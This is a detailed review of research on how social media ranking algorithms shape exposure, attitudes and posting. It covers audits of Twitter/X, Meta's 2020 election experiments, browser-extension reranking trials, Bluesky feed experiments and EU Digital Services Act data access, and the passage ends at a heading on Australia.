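One audit design compares a person's algorithmic feed with the chronological feed the same person would have had at that moment, so differences between people in age, politics or habits can't explain the result. The design also accounts for whom the person follows. Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but someone who follows emotional accounts will see emotional posts under any ranking method.

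In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users for the audit reported in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets of each participant's algorithmic feed while an overlay hid them. The researchers also used Twitter's API to collect the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two feeds mixed in random order.

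An audit that compares a platform's feed with a chronological feed of followed accounts cannot separate the effect of ranking from the effect of adding posts by strangers. Suppose 10 per cent of posts by followed accounts are angry, compared with 30 per cent of posts by strangers. A feed that drew half its posts from each group at random would be 20 per cent angry. The auditor would find twice as much anger as in the chronological feed, even though the ranking method ignored anger. To separate the two effects, the auditor would need to know which posts the platform considered but did not show, and this design does not reveal them.

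The design has also become harder to repeat. Twitter withdrew free API access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

### What Twitter's algorithm amplified

The table shows how the algorithmic feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. One standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a rating and the average rating in the chronological feed.

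| Participants' ratings | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | not asked | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards opponents | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings towards own side | not asked | +0.08 |
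| Wanting to see tweets like this one | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm increased anger more than any other emotion, especially in political tweets. Participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, but they liked its political choices less than the political tweets in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had GPT-4 label the tweets instead, so the pattern does not depend only on how participants read their opponents' tweets.

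The changes in feeling are reactions to single tweets, recorded immediately after reading, so they don't contradict Guess and colleagues, who found no detectable change in attitudes. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

The algorithm also influences whom people follow and what authors write, so it partly shapes the chronological feed too. The audit may therefore underestimate the algorithm's long-term effect on what people see.

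### Ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted

Engagement-based ranking relies on revealed preferences, which a platform infers from what people do. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same tweets, about 20 per person, using stated preferences, which are what people say they want. They scored a tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not want more. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the new feed.

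This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's engagement-based feed. Most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents, and most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about equally common in both feeds. Readers' feelings towards the two sides did not differ significantly between the feeds.

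Many tweets tie because there are only three possible scores. If a participant wanted six tweets, was indifferent to eight and rejected six, the researchers had to fill four of the ten places from the eight tied tweets. They first chose among these at random. When they broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing more tweets from the reader's own side. The tie-breaking rule can matter as much as the preferences, so a study that ranks by stated preference should report it.

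The small pool of tweets also limits how far the result generalizes. Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of them, so participants may have had few polite tweets by opponents to choose from. A platform with thousands of candidates might be able to satisfy users without removing the other side's tweets.

### Why replies may bring more disliked posts

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether X promotes posts that express its users' values. In September and October 2024, 715 US users installed a browser extension that collected their For You feeds and the feeds of accounts they followed. The researchers measured each user's values on a standard list of 19, including tradition, caring and protecting nature. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values expressed in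 each post.

The researchers then looked only at posts by followed accounts and estimated how much each value raised or lowered a post's chance of promotion to the For You feed. This avoids the problem of strangers' posts but leaves out much of what X recommends. Posts about conformity, security and tradition had the largest increases in their chance of promotion, while posts about caring and dependability became less likely to be promoted.

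The table shows the correlation between users' own ranking of the 19 values and other rankings of the same values. A negative figure means values ranked high in one tended to be ranked low in the other.

| Users' own values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that X's algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
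| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The accounts people followed generally shared their values, with a correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. The mismatch appeared when the algorithm chose among those accounts' posts. In a replication, the correlation between users' values and those the algorithm promoted was again negative for Democrats, at −0.20, but slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.04.

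Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies cause the mismatch. When a user replies to object to a post that offends them, the ranking model predicts that they will reply to similar posts. Because the 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like, those posts rise in the feed, and the user sees more posts that offend them.

They offer two reasons why the loop would affect Democrats more. Democrats replied to posts that conflicted with their values, while Republicans replied to posts that slightly matched theirs. Posts with high engagement across X also tended to express values more common among Republicans, so Democrats had more posts to argue with.

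The evidence for this explanation is thin. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagement, which would be only about 65 of the 961 labelled engagements from 149 people. The researchers did not test whether replying causes more such posts to appear. The comparison also appears to use the algorithm's average effect on each value across all participants. If so, part of the gap between the parties could arise without any personal feedback, because Republicans care more about the values that X promotes to everyone. An experiment could test the feedback loop by asking a random half of participants not to reply for a few weeks and comparing their feeds with the others'.

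404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) gives some support for the explanation. It quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who said the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to "ragebait". Bier added that X had recently given replies to friends' posts a 15-fold boost, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He published no data, but if he is right, the 2024 results describe a feed that X has since changed.

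Concern about political bias in X's feed predates Elon Musk's purchase of the platform. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022), which Epstein and colleagues cite, found months before the purchase that the platform amplified conservative content.

### Test accounts

Researchers can also audit a feed without recruiting anyone, by creating accounts and controlling what they do. For example, two new accounts might follow the same people, with one liking only posts about immigration and the other only posts about football. If their feeds then diverge, the likes are the probable cause. Feeds also vary by chance, so researchers need several accounts that behave identically to measure this variation.

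Test accounts show what a platform recommends in response to a given pattern of behaviour, but not how many people behave that way. A script that accepts every suggestion may reach extreme material that a person would have skipped. Guidotti, Patania and colleagues (2025) object in *Why am I seeing this?* that such audits rely on tests that may not reflect how a platform works at full scale. Researchers also cannot see the candidate pool, although they can choose which accounts contribute to it.

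The long dispute over YouTube shows why researchers need to distinguish what a platform recommends from what viewers do. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* describes an early audit which found that YouTube's recommendations often led from milder "alt-lite" channels to more extreme "alt-right" ones. Some later evidence suggests that YouTube began steering viewers towards mainstream media after it changed its algorithm around 2019. Other studies, summarised by Milli and colleagues, found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other sites. An audit can correctly identify a path that few viewers take, and its findings can become outdated when the company changes the algorithm.

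### Inferring a hidden recommender

Suppose researchers have a record of what users did but not of what the platform showed them. Guidotti and colleagues propose working backwards from the behaviour. They list recommenders that the platform might be using and simulate what each would have shown. For each recommender, they train a model to predict users' next actions from their past behaviour and those simulated recommendations. The recommender whose model makes the best predictions is the most plausible. The measure of error is

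**loss = −sum over all observed outcomes of ln(probability the model gave to that outcome)**

For example, a model that assumes collaborative filtering might assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 to what two users did, for a loss of 0.92. A model that assumes popularity ranking might assign 0.6 and 0.4, for a loss of 1.43. Collaborative filtering would be the better explanation because its loss is lower.

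To test the method, researchers need data from a platform whose recommender they already know, and such data are rare. Guidotti and colleagues therefore used academic publishing, treating authors as users and co-authorship as engagement. They trained a model of how authors choose collaborators, combined it with a known recommender to generate artificial collaborations, and checked whether the method could identify that recommender. It did in most conditions. In the others, the results favoured a comparison model that used information about authors' real future behaviour, which no working recommender could have.

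Guidotti, Donabauer and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recognizing Social Media Recommenders Under Absent Recommendations*, developed the test further with a database of more than 5 million papers. When a collaborative filter called LightGCN had generated the data, the candidates had these losses:

| Assumed recommender | Average loss | Standard deviation over five test runs |
|---|---|---|
| LightGCN (correct) | 0.09 | 0.06 |
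| NAIS, another collaborative filter | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Popular papers on the author's topics | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| No recommender | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Most popular papers | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The correct recommender fitted best, and both collaborative filters fitted far better than popularity ranking. The gap between the two filters was no larger than the variation between runs, so the method is better at identifying the type of recommender than the specific algorithm.

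The method has not been tested on social media. Choosing a co-author takes far more thought than liking a post, and the artificial authors behaved as the researchers' own model specified. The method can also choose only from the candidates it starts with, and a platform's learned ranking model would not match any of them exactly. Neither study included a chronological feed. A useful next step would be to test the method on a mock platform, where researchers know the ranking algorithm and have human behaviour to analyse.

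### What people say they prefer

In a September 2026 poll, 46 per cent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, the figures were 38 and 44 per cent, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. People who enjoy algorithmic feeds may use social media more, or heavy use may give the algorithm enough data to serve them well. The poll cannot distinguish between these explanations.

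Because of this split, which feed comes out ahead can also depend on whether a platform counts people or hours. Comparing feeds by total time spent gives the most weight to the heaviest users, who are the group most favourable to the algorithm.

People's use of a feed is not clear evidence that they prefer it. Most of Gauthier and colleagues' participants had been using X's algorithmic feed before the study, but some may have kept the setting they were given. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a choice between profiled and non-profiled feeds, and the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise platforms to present the options equally, avoid nudging users towards the profiled one and respect their choice. Where platforms follow this advice, the share of people using each feed will be better evidence of preference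 than it is now.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) advises platforms to stop collecting data for profiling while a user has the non-profiled feed switched on. This would complicate European audits that compare a user's algorithmic and chronological feeds, because the algorithmic feed of someone who had long used the chronological one would rely on old data.

Stated preferences depend on what researchers ask about. YouGov asked about kinds of feed, while Milli and colleagues asked about individual tweets. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults distinguished between posts that attract engagement and posts that an ideal feed should prioritise. They also judged whole feeds, considering the balance and diversity of perspectives. Someone might reject each of five posts by political opponents but still object to a feed without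 any such posts, which a survey about single posts would not show.

Another approach is to let people choose the values they want a feed to promote. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found no relationship between the order of feeds ranked this way and the order of the same users' engagement-based feeds. This shows that engagement is a poor guide to the values people choose, but it doesn't show that they would be happier with the new feed after a month. Ziv Epstein, who led the study of values on X, warned in the interview with 404 Media that such feeds could create "value echo chambers".

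What users do and what they say they want are both incomplete evidence of their preferences. A person may click on an insult and regret it, or ask for serious news and never read it. Researchers who compare ranking methods should measure both and report where they disagree, since the method that keeps users on the site longest can still show them less of what they say they value.

### Access to platform data under Article 40

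European law may offer a way to see the candidate pool. Article 40 of the DSA requires platforms and search engines that reach at least 10 per cent of the EU population each month to give researchers access to data. The requirement covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, and the European Commission added Reddit in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to request platform data. Under Article 40(12), they apply directly to the platform for publicly accessible data. Under Article 40(4), they can seek non-public data. Agence Europe reported in *DSA* (2025) that the rules for this second route took effect on 29 October 2025 and cover the operation of recommendation systems.

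An application for non-public data goes through several stages:

1. The researcher considers whether public data would be enough, a step required by Ireland's media regulator in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.
2. The researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that applicants must show that the data are necessary and proportionate for studying systemic risks, which include harm to elections and civic discourse.
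3. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established decides. For most platforms, that country is Ireland.
4. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. The platform can suggest how to provide them, but under the rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the coordinator is not bound by the suggestion.

To study ranking, researchers would find it most useful to request every candidate post, its score and its final position for a sample of occasions when users opened the app. They could then sort the same candidates by time and measure what the ranking method alone had changed. They could also ask for the results of the platform's own product tests.

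Progress on giving vetted researchers access to data under the Digital Services Act has been slow. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Irish law firm Matheson, in its note *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, expected the first reasoned request soon. But on 16 September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that coordinators had not yet approved any applications, Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

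According to Weller, researchers need a separate application for each platform, with detailed plans for protecting the data. They also have to guess what a platform stores, because the catalogues meant to list available data remain superficial. Researchers outside the EU can apply, but their research must concern risks within the EU.

Access to public data is further along but uneven, since platforms disagree about what counts as public and run their own application processes. The European Commission lists a fine on X among its measures to enforce this access, which Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* puts at €120 million. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the Digital Services Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Weller advises researchers to combine official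 access with other methods, such as scraping web pages and asking users to donate their data.

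## Randomised experiments on live platforms

Experiments on live platforms change the feeds of people using their own accounts and following accounts they chose. Some researchers switch participants between feeds the platform already offers. Others reorder posts before they appear on screen, or build new feeds on a network that allows it. The experiments below test time-based ranking, engagement-based ranking, and methods that score posts by what they say or who wrote them. None tests EdgeRank, PageRank or collaborative filtering as a separate condition.

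### Switching the algorithm off

In August 2020, adults in the United States saw an invitation at the top of their Facebook or Instagram feeds. Participants agreed to answer five surveys and share their activity data. From 24 September to 23 December, Guess and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of them chronological feeds and left the rest on Meta's usual ranking.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the chronological feed on Facebook cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent of what people saw, and those from sources on the other side fell from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent. The share from sources that leaned neither way or had no measured leaning therefore grew from about 26 to 33 per cent.

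None of this detectably changed polarization, knowledge of the election or turnout. One reason may be that less incivility and more untrustworthy content could push attitudes in opposite directions. Participants also spent some of the time they saved on other algorithmic feeds. According to Iyer, they used TikTok 36 per cent more and YouTube 20 per cent more.

Other experiments in the same collaboration with Meta also changed feeds without measurably changing attitudes. One removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, and another cut exposure to like-minded sources by about a third. In July 2026 the project published a test that removed content from sources that repeatedly post falsehoods. This did not measurably shift users' beliefs, according to *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology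 Sydney. Most users had seen little of this content, so removing it could hardly have changed much for them, and an average over all users is weak evidence about the minority who saw a lot.

Meta's involvement has been controversial. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

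### A control feed that changed midway

The most damaging criticism of the chronological-feed experiment concerns its control group. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the 2020 election to make untrustworthy news less visible, and that the original paper did not report them. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that the share of Facebook news views that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24 per cent after election day.

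The experiment found that the untrustworthy share was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes lowered the algorithmic share by 24 per cent throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the gap without them would have been about 22 per cent. But 40 of the experiment's 91 days came before election day, and if the changes had an effect only from then on, the gap would have been about 32 per cent. On either assumption, Facebook's algorithm would still have shown a smaller share of untrustworthy content than time order did, though the difference would have been less than the published figure. The estimate is rough because the two datasets define "untrustworthy" differently and Meta has not disclosed when it made most of the changes.

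Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. This is a fair caveat about other algorithms, but readers could not learn from it that the algorithm being tested had changed during the study.

The emergency changes cast less doubt on the null result for attitudes than on the result for exposure. They probably widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the two groups, and the groups' attitudes still did not measurably differ. However, the chronological feed was compared with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm, so the experiment can't rule out that people would have benefited from leaving the ordinary version.

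Bagchi and colleagues argue more generally that, although researchers register their plans in advance, platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, and a company that knew it was being studied could change its ranking to look better.

### Switching the algorithm on

Everyone in the Meta experiment started on the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could only test the effect of removing it. On X, Gauthier and colleagues could also test the effect of introducing it, because about a quarter of their participants had already chosen the chronological feed. They worked without X's cooperation, using the polling company YouGov to recruit people who used X at least several times a month. They paid participants to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who let a browser extension record their setting, 89 per cent were on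 the feed they had been assigned.

The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
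| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column, and none in the second, are statistically significant. On an index combining every question on policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

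The switching-off comparison had 3,759 people, three times as many as the other, so a small sample doesn't explain why switching off had no effect. The estimate and p-value imply a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations. A full reversal of the first effect would be −0.12, which the study was large enough to detect but did not find.

Affective polarization did not change in either direction. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about the parties are too fixed to change in a few weeks, whereas opinions about a recent indictment or a distant war are less settled. The shift in opinions seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. A study that measured only feelings about the parties, as many do, would have found no political effect of X's algorithm.

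### Follows that outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues' proposed explanation for the asymmetry starts with the posts the algorithm showed. The algorithmic feed contained 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 per cent more from political activists than the chronological feed. Conservative posts were 20 per cent more common and liberal posts 3 per cent more common.

People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists. Those follows remain when the algorithm is switched off, so the activists' posts also appear in the chronological feed. Someone who has used the algorithmic feed for years may have built up many such follows, so returning to the chronological feed leaves much of the algorithm's influence in place. People who have only used the chronological feed have no such follows, and the algorithm can still change whom they follow.

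This would also explain Meta's null result, and it fits the finding that switching the algorithm off did not change the kinds of account people followed. But the evidence is thin. The researchers had follow lists for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed, so a difference of 3.7 percentage points amounts to about ten people. Twice as large a share changed their view of Zelensky, so much of the persuasion probably came directly from posts in the feed, while new follows help explain why it might last. The researchers also did not randomly assign the follows, so people whose opinions were already moving may have been the ones who followed activists.

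The starting feed is a bigger problem, because participants had chosen it. X's default was the algorithmic feed, and anyone on the chronological one had changed the setting or kept an earlier choice. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other's age, education and other recorded traits, and the asymmetry remained. But they could not reweight for traits they had not measured. For instance, people who want control over what they read may both choose time order and react more strongly when they lose it.

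Within each starting group, users were randomly assigned to switch or stay, so the estimated effect of switching the algorithm on is sound for people who had chosen the chronological feed. The claim of persistence depends on comparing the two starting groups, and that comparison is doubtful. A longer experiment could settle the question by moving a group of chronological users to the algorithm for seven weeks, then returning a random half of them to the chronological feed for another seven. If the returning half kept their new opinions, mainly when they had also kept their new follows, the explanation would be much stronger. A platform could also assign each new account's first feed at random.

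### Re-ranking inside the browser

Switching participants between a platform's own feeds tests only those feeds. To test others, researchers can use a browser extension, a small program that participants add to Chrome or a similar browser. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe this method in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*. When someone opens X on a computer, the platform's server sends a batch of posts to the browser. The extension intercepts the batch before it reaches the screen and sends the text to the researchers' server, where a model scores each post. The extension then displays the posts in a new order based on the scores. It can also insert a short survey between two posts.

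A browser extension can easily move a post down the feed by holding it back until the user has scrolled past, say, 100 more posts. Moving a post up is harder, because the extension only receives posts that the platform has already selected. If the platform selected them for engagement, a researcher who wants to promote calmer posts may find few. Researchers can instead write new posts, monitor a list of suitable accounts or take posts from other participants' feeds, but each of these methods changes the pool of candidate posts as well as their order.

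Scoring posts takes time, and people notice a slow feed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, sent the posts in every participant's feed through their server, including the control group's, and returned them after exactly half a second. Any annoyance at the delay was therefore the same in every group.

The method has two limits that better engineering won't remove entirely. Extensions work in desktop browsers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Extensions also change one person's feed at a time, so researchers cannot easily use them to study spillover, which requires changing the feeds of a whole group of friends together.

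### Ranking by what posts say

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes the first large experiment to use the method. For ten days before the 2024 US election, one model picked out political posts and a large language model scored them for hostile and antidemocratic content. The experiment changed people's feelings towards the other party by about two degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, but only temporarily.

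The paper attributes the contrast with Meta's null results to the way feeds polarize people, which it argues happens through particular kinds of post. On this account, a chronological feed, or one with fewer like-minded sources, changes many other things and affects those posts only incidentally. The experiment supports the first claim, since changing exposure to hostile posts changed feelings in both directions. It does not show that hostile content is why the Meta experiments found no effect, because the platform, the year and the length of the study also differed.

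Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects last and whether they extend beyond X. They held a competition for ranking methods that might reduce conflict, and a panel of researchers judged the entries. Three winners and two methods chosen by the organisers ran on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, from September 2024 to February 2025. The sample was 9,386 people, including 2,729 in the control group. "Bridging" content here has qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, or appeals to both parties.

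| Ranker | What it did | Change in affective polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved posts and comments with bridging qualities up | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved insults, identity attacks and moral outrage down | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
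| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

The pooled effect is tiny, enough to move the person in the middle of a bell curve to about the 49th percentile. It includes a 1.5-degree fall in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the two-degree change in the earlier X experiment, but that figure covers only feelings towards the other party.

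The evidence that the effect is real is also weaker than the size of the study suggests. The pooled result passes the usual 5 per cent threshold, but the researchers had registered ten primary outcomes. If the rankers did nothing and the outcomes were unrelated, there would still be a 40 per cent chance that at least one would pass. All five rankers showed a fall in polarization, but these results are not independent because each ranker was compared with the same control group. If that group became slightly more polarized by chance, all five rankers would look effective. The prior plan to pool the rankers and the earlier result on X both strengthen the evidence, but repeating the experiment with the two most promising rankers would strengthen it more.

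Only the first two rankers in the table kept the candidate pool unchanged, so only they test ranking by itself. The one that also demoted hostile posts had a significant effect and the other did not, but the difference between the two was not significant, so it would be premature to conclude that demotion works and promotion doesn't.

Many participants also dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 55 per cent kept it for a week, and 3,739 answered the last survey in January 2025. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout rates differed between experimental groups. Still, the final attitude data cover only about two-fifths of those who kept the extension for a week, after three to four months of altered feeds rather than the full six.

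### What the new rankings cost

Platforms usually object that healthier feeds would drive people away. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. The researchers do not know why X differed. The increase on X shows that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the one that keeps people longest, but the result doesn't cover phones, where platforms earn much of their money.

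Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers accounted for most of this decline. News can be depressing, and posts that contradict a person's assumptions can be irritating. Both rankers may also have displaced posts that people valued. The ranker that demoted hostile posts reduced polarization without significantly worsening reported experience, so it is the better candidate for a platform to try.

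The Prosocial Ranking Challenge study found a small effect while the rankers were running. Its announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, says that the effects of changing an algorithm are "permanent, and potentially compounding", but the study doesn't establish either. Nobody surveyed participants after they had gone back to their old feeds, and nobody has tested whether a second year would add to the effect of the first.

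### Building feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky removes many of the limits of a browser extension. Anyone can run a ranking algorithm there and offer the resulting feed to other users, who see it alongside Bluesky's own feeds. Researchers can therefore write the whole ranking method themselves, and it works on phones. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a custom feed for academic papers, reports that the network had about 40 million users in October 2025, over a million of them active each day.

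William Brady and colleagues compared three feeds over eight weeks around the 2024 US election. They recruited 2,000 active Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. One feed was chronological, and another ranked posts by predicted engagement, as X and Facebook do. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the prominence of the small number of accounts that post constantly and take extreme positions.

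Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with the chronological feed. *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), published by Kellogg Insight at the same university's business school, reports that political posts rose by 57.3 per cent after the election, so the figure of nearly 80 per cent may apply to outrage alone. The researchers wrote the ranking methods themselves, so nobody could have changed the control feed without their knowledge, as Meta did in 2020.

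People on the engagement-based feed came to overestimate their network's hostility to the other party. They also misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts, but Northwestern's news release and Kellogg Insight contradict each other about the direction. According to Kellogg Insight, users underestimated others' tolerance of toxicity. Brady suggests that they had seen toxic posts attract angry replies and took the replies as disapproval. Kellogg Insight's version fits better with the news release's remark that the researchers had not expected the result.

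The feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. Very few participants engaged with toxic or outraged posts. A few very active accounts produce most of these posts and most of the reactions to them, and engagement-based ranking treats their engagement as a sign of what everyone wants.

The third feed reduced exposure to toxic and outraged posts, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than people on the engagement-based feed did. Kellogg Insight says the feed only reduced the prominence of the most extreme accounts, without assessing content, while the news release says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear. If the news release is right, some of the fall in toxicity follows directly from the ranking rule. Researchers who want to copy the feed should therefore work from the published method. Bluesky's users also lean left, and a feed that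 amplifies outrage may have different effects in a more divided network.

### Nine copies of a news feed

All the experiments so far assigned feeds to individuals. A trial on Bluesky's Graze Trending News feed instead assigns users to separate copies of the feed, much as Music Lab did with songs. Gaffney (2026) registered the plan in May in *A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence*. The trial compares three ranking rules, with three copies of the feed for each rule and about 1,000 users per copy. Each copy scores posts partly on its own users' interactions and partly on totals from across Bluesky. Early likes in one copy can therefore push a post higher there than in the other copies, although they also add to the totals that all nine copies use.

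One rule resembles the existing feed, which counts likes, replies and reposts and favours newer posts. The other two divide a post's interactions by the number of times people have seen it, so that a post does not keep winning merely because it is already on display. A post that has had two views and one like would then score 50 per cent, which is mostly luck. The rules correct for this by mixing in some imaginary views at the average rate:

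**score = (interactions + k × average rate) ÷ (views + k)**

Suppose the average rate is 5 per cent. With *k* at 10, a post with one like from two views scores 12.5 per cent and beats a post with 20 likes from 200 views, which scores 9.8. With *k* at 100, they score 5.9 and 8.3 per cent, and the post with more views comes first. A small *k* lets posts with few views rise sooner, but it also gives the first few users more influence over the ranking.

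The researchers first expected both new rules to make success less concentrated and more predictable from one copy to the next. In June, before the main intervention began, they amended the plan to predict a trade-off, in which spreading attention more evenly may make it more arbitrary which posts succeed.

Under the amended schedule, the new rankings were to run from 23 June to 23 September 2026 and the trial was to end in March 2027. There are no findings to report yet. With only three copies per rule, the researchers plan to treat each hour's new posts as a separate market, which gives them far more observations. But each copy keeps the same 1,000 users throughout, so one unusually active group could skew every hour's results in the same direction. The copies are also not fully independent, because all nine use the Bluesky-wide totals and show them to users.

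### What ranking teaches people who post

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers have concentrated too much on readers. Ranking also rewards some messages over others, and people who post see what spreads and produce more of it. This gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone, including people who never use the algorithmic feed. On this view, ranking could cause serious long-term harm even if the evidence of short-term persuasion is weak.

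An experiment on individuals would miss how an algorithm changes what people post across the platform. Suppose 10 per cent of posts are hostile, and the algorithm is twice as likely to show a hostile post as any other. Over a year, posters learn that hostile posts reach more people, and the hostile share rises to 15 per cent.

| | Hostile share of the algorithmic feed | Hostile share of a chronological feed |
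|---|---|---|
| Before posters adapt | 18% | 10% |
| After posters adapt | 26% | 15% |

After that year, the algorithm has raised the hostile share of posts in users' feeds from 10 to 26 per cent, an increase of 16 percentage points. A researcher who then switches some users to time order will find only 11 points less hostility in their feeds, because both groups see posts by the same authors, who are still writing for the algorithm. Randomly assigning more readers would make the estimate of 11 more precise but would not correct this error.

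The Bluesky experiment did not test this, because Brady and colleagues changed what participants read, not how widely their posts were shown. Participants had no new reason to post differently, so the lack of change in their posting is not evidence against the claim. A sample of 2,000 ordinary users would also include few of the small number of accounts that supply most of the outrage.

In a related argument, Stray and colleagues expect that their own rankers would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone, because the change would reach phones, less polarized people share less polarizing posts, and journalists and politicians would adjust to what the new ranking promotes. The first reason is hard to dispute, and earlier research on how people learn to express outrage online gives some support to the second.

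The third could go either way, since posters respond to the score and not to the quality it is meant to represent. In the same study, the team had planned to reward nuance but dropped the measure after finding that it mostly picked up comment length. That mistake does little harm in an experiment where nobody writes for the ranker. But if a platform had used the measure for everyone, people who wanted an audience would have learned to write longer comments without needing to be any more thoughtful.

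Clementson's article is a commentary and does not measure how much or how fast the supply of posts changes. The mechanism is plausible, so a null result from individuals does not prove that a ranking method is harmless to public discourse. But the effect on supply could also be small. Researchers could measure it by randomising authors instead of readers. On a popular Bluesky feed, for example, they could give extra reach to calm posts by a random half of authors for six months, then compare what the two halves write.

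### Australia's chronological defaults

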